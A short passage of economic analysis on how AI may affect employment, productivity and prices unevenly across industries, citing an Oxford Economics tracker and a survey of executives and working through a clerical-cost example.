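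Employment effects therefore seem more likely to appear first in certain occupations across many industries, and they may be hard to see in industry totals. Oxford Economics' *US AI tracker* (2026) reports that AI has raised both hiring and layoffs in the information sector, while net employment has barely moved.

Productivity is likely to rise sooner in some industries than in others. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected the largest gains in high-skill services and finance, at more than 2% in 2026, probably because general models can do some of the core work there.

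AI's effect on prices should also vary by industry, even if it makes the same occupation cheaper everywhere. If clerical work accounts for 30% of an insurer's costs and 5% of a builder's, making that work 20% cheaper cuts the insurer's total costs by 6% and the builder's by 1%. The insurer can then cut its prices by more, but it may not do so until a competitor does.
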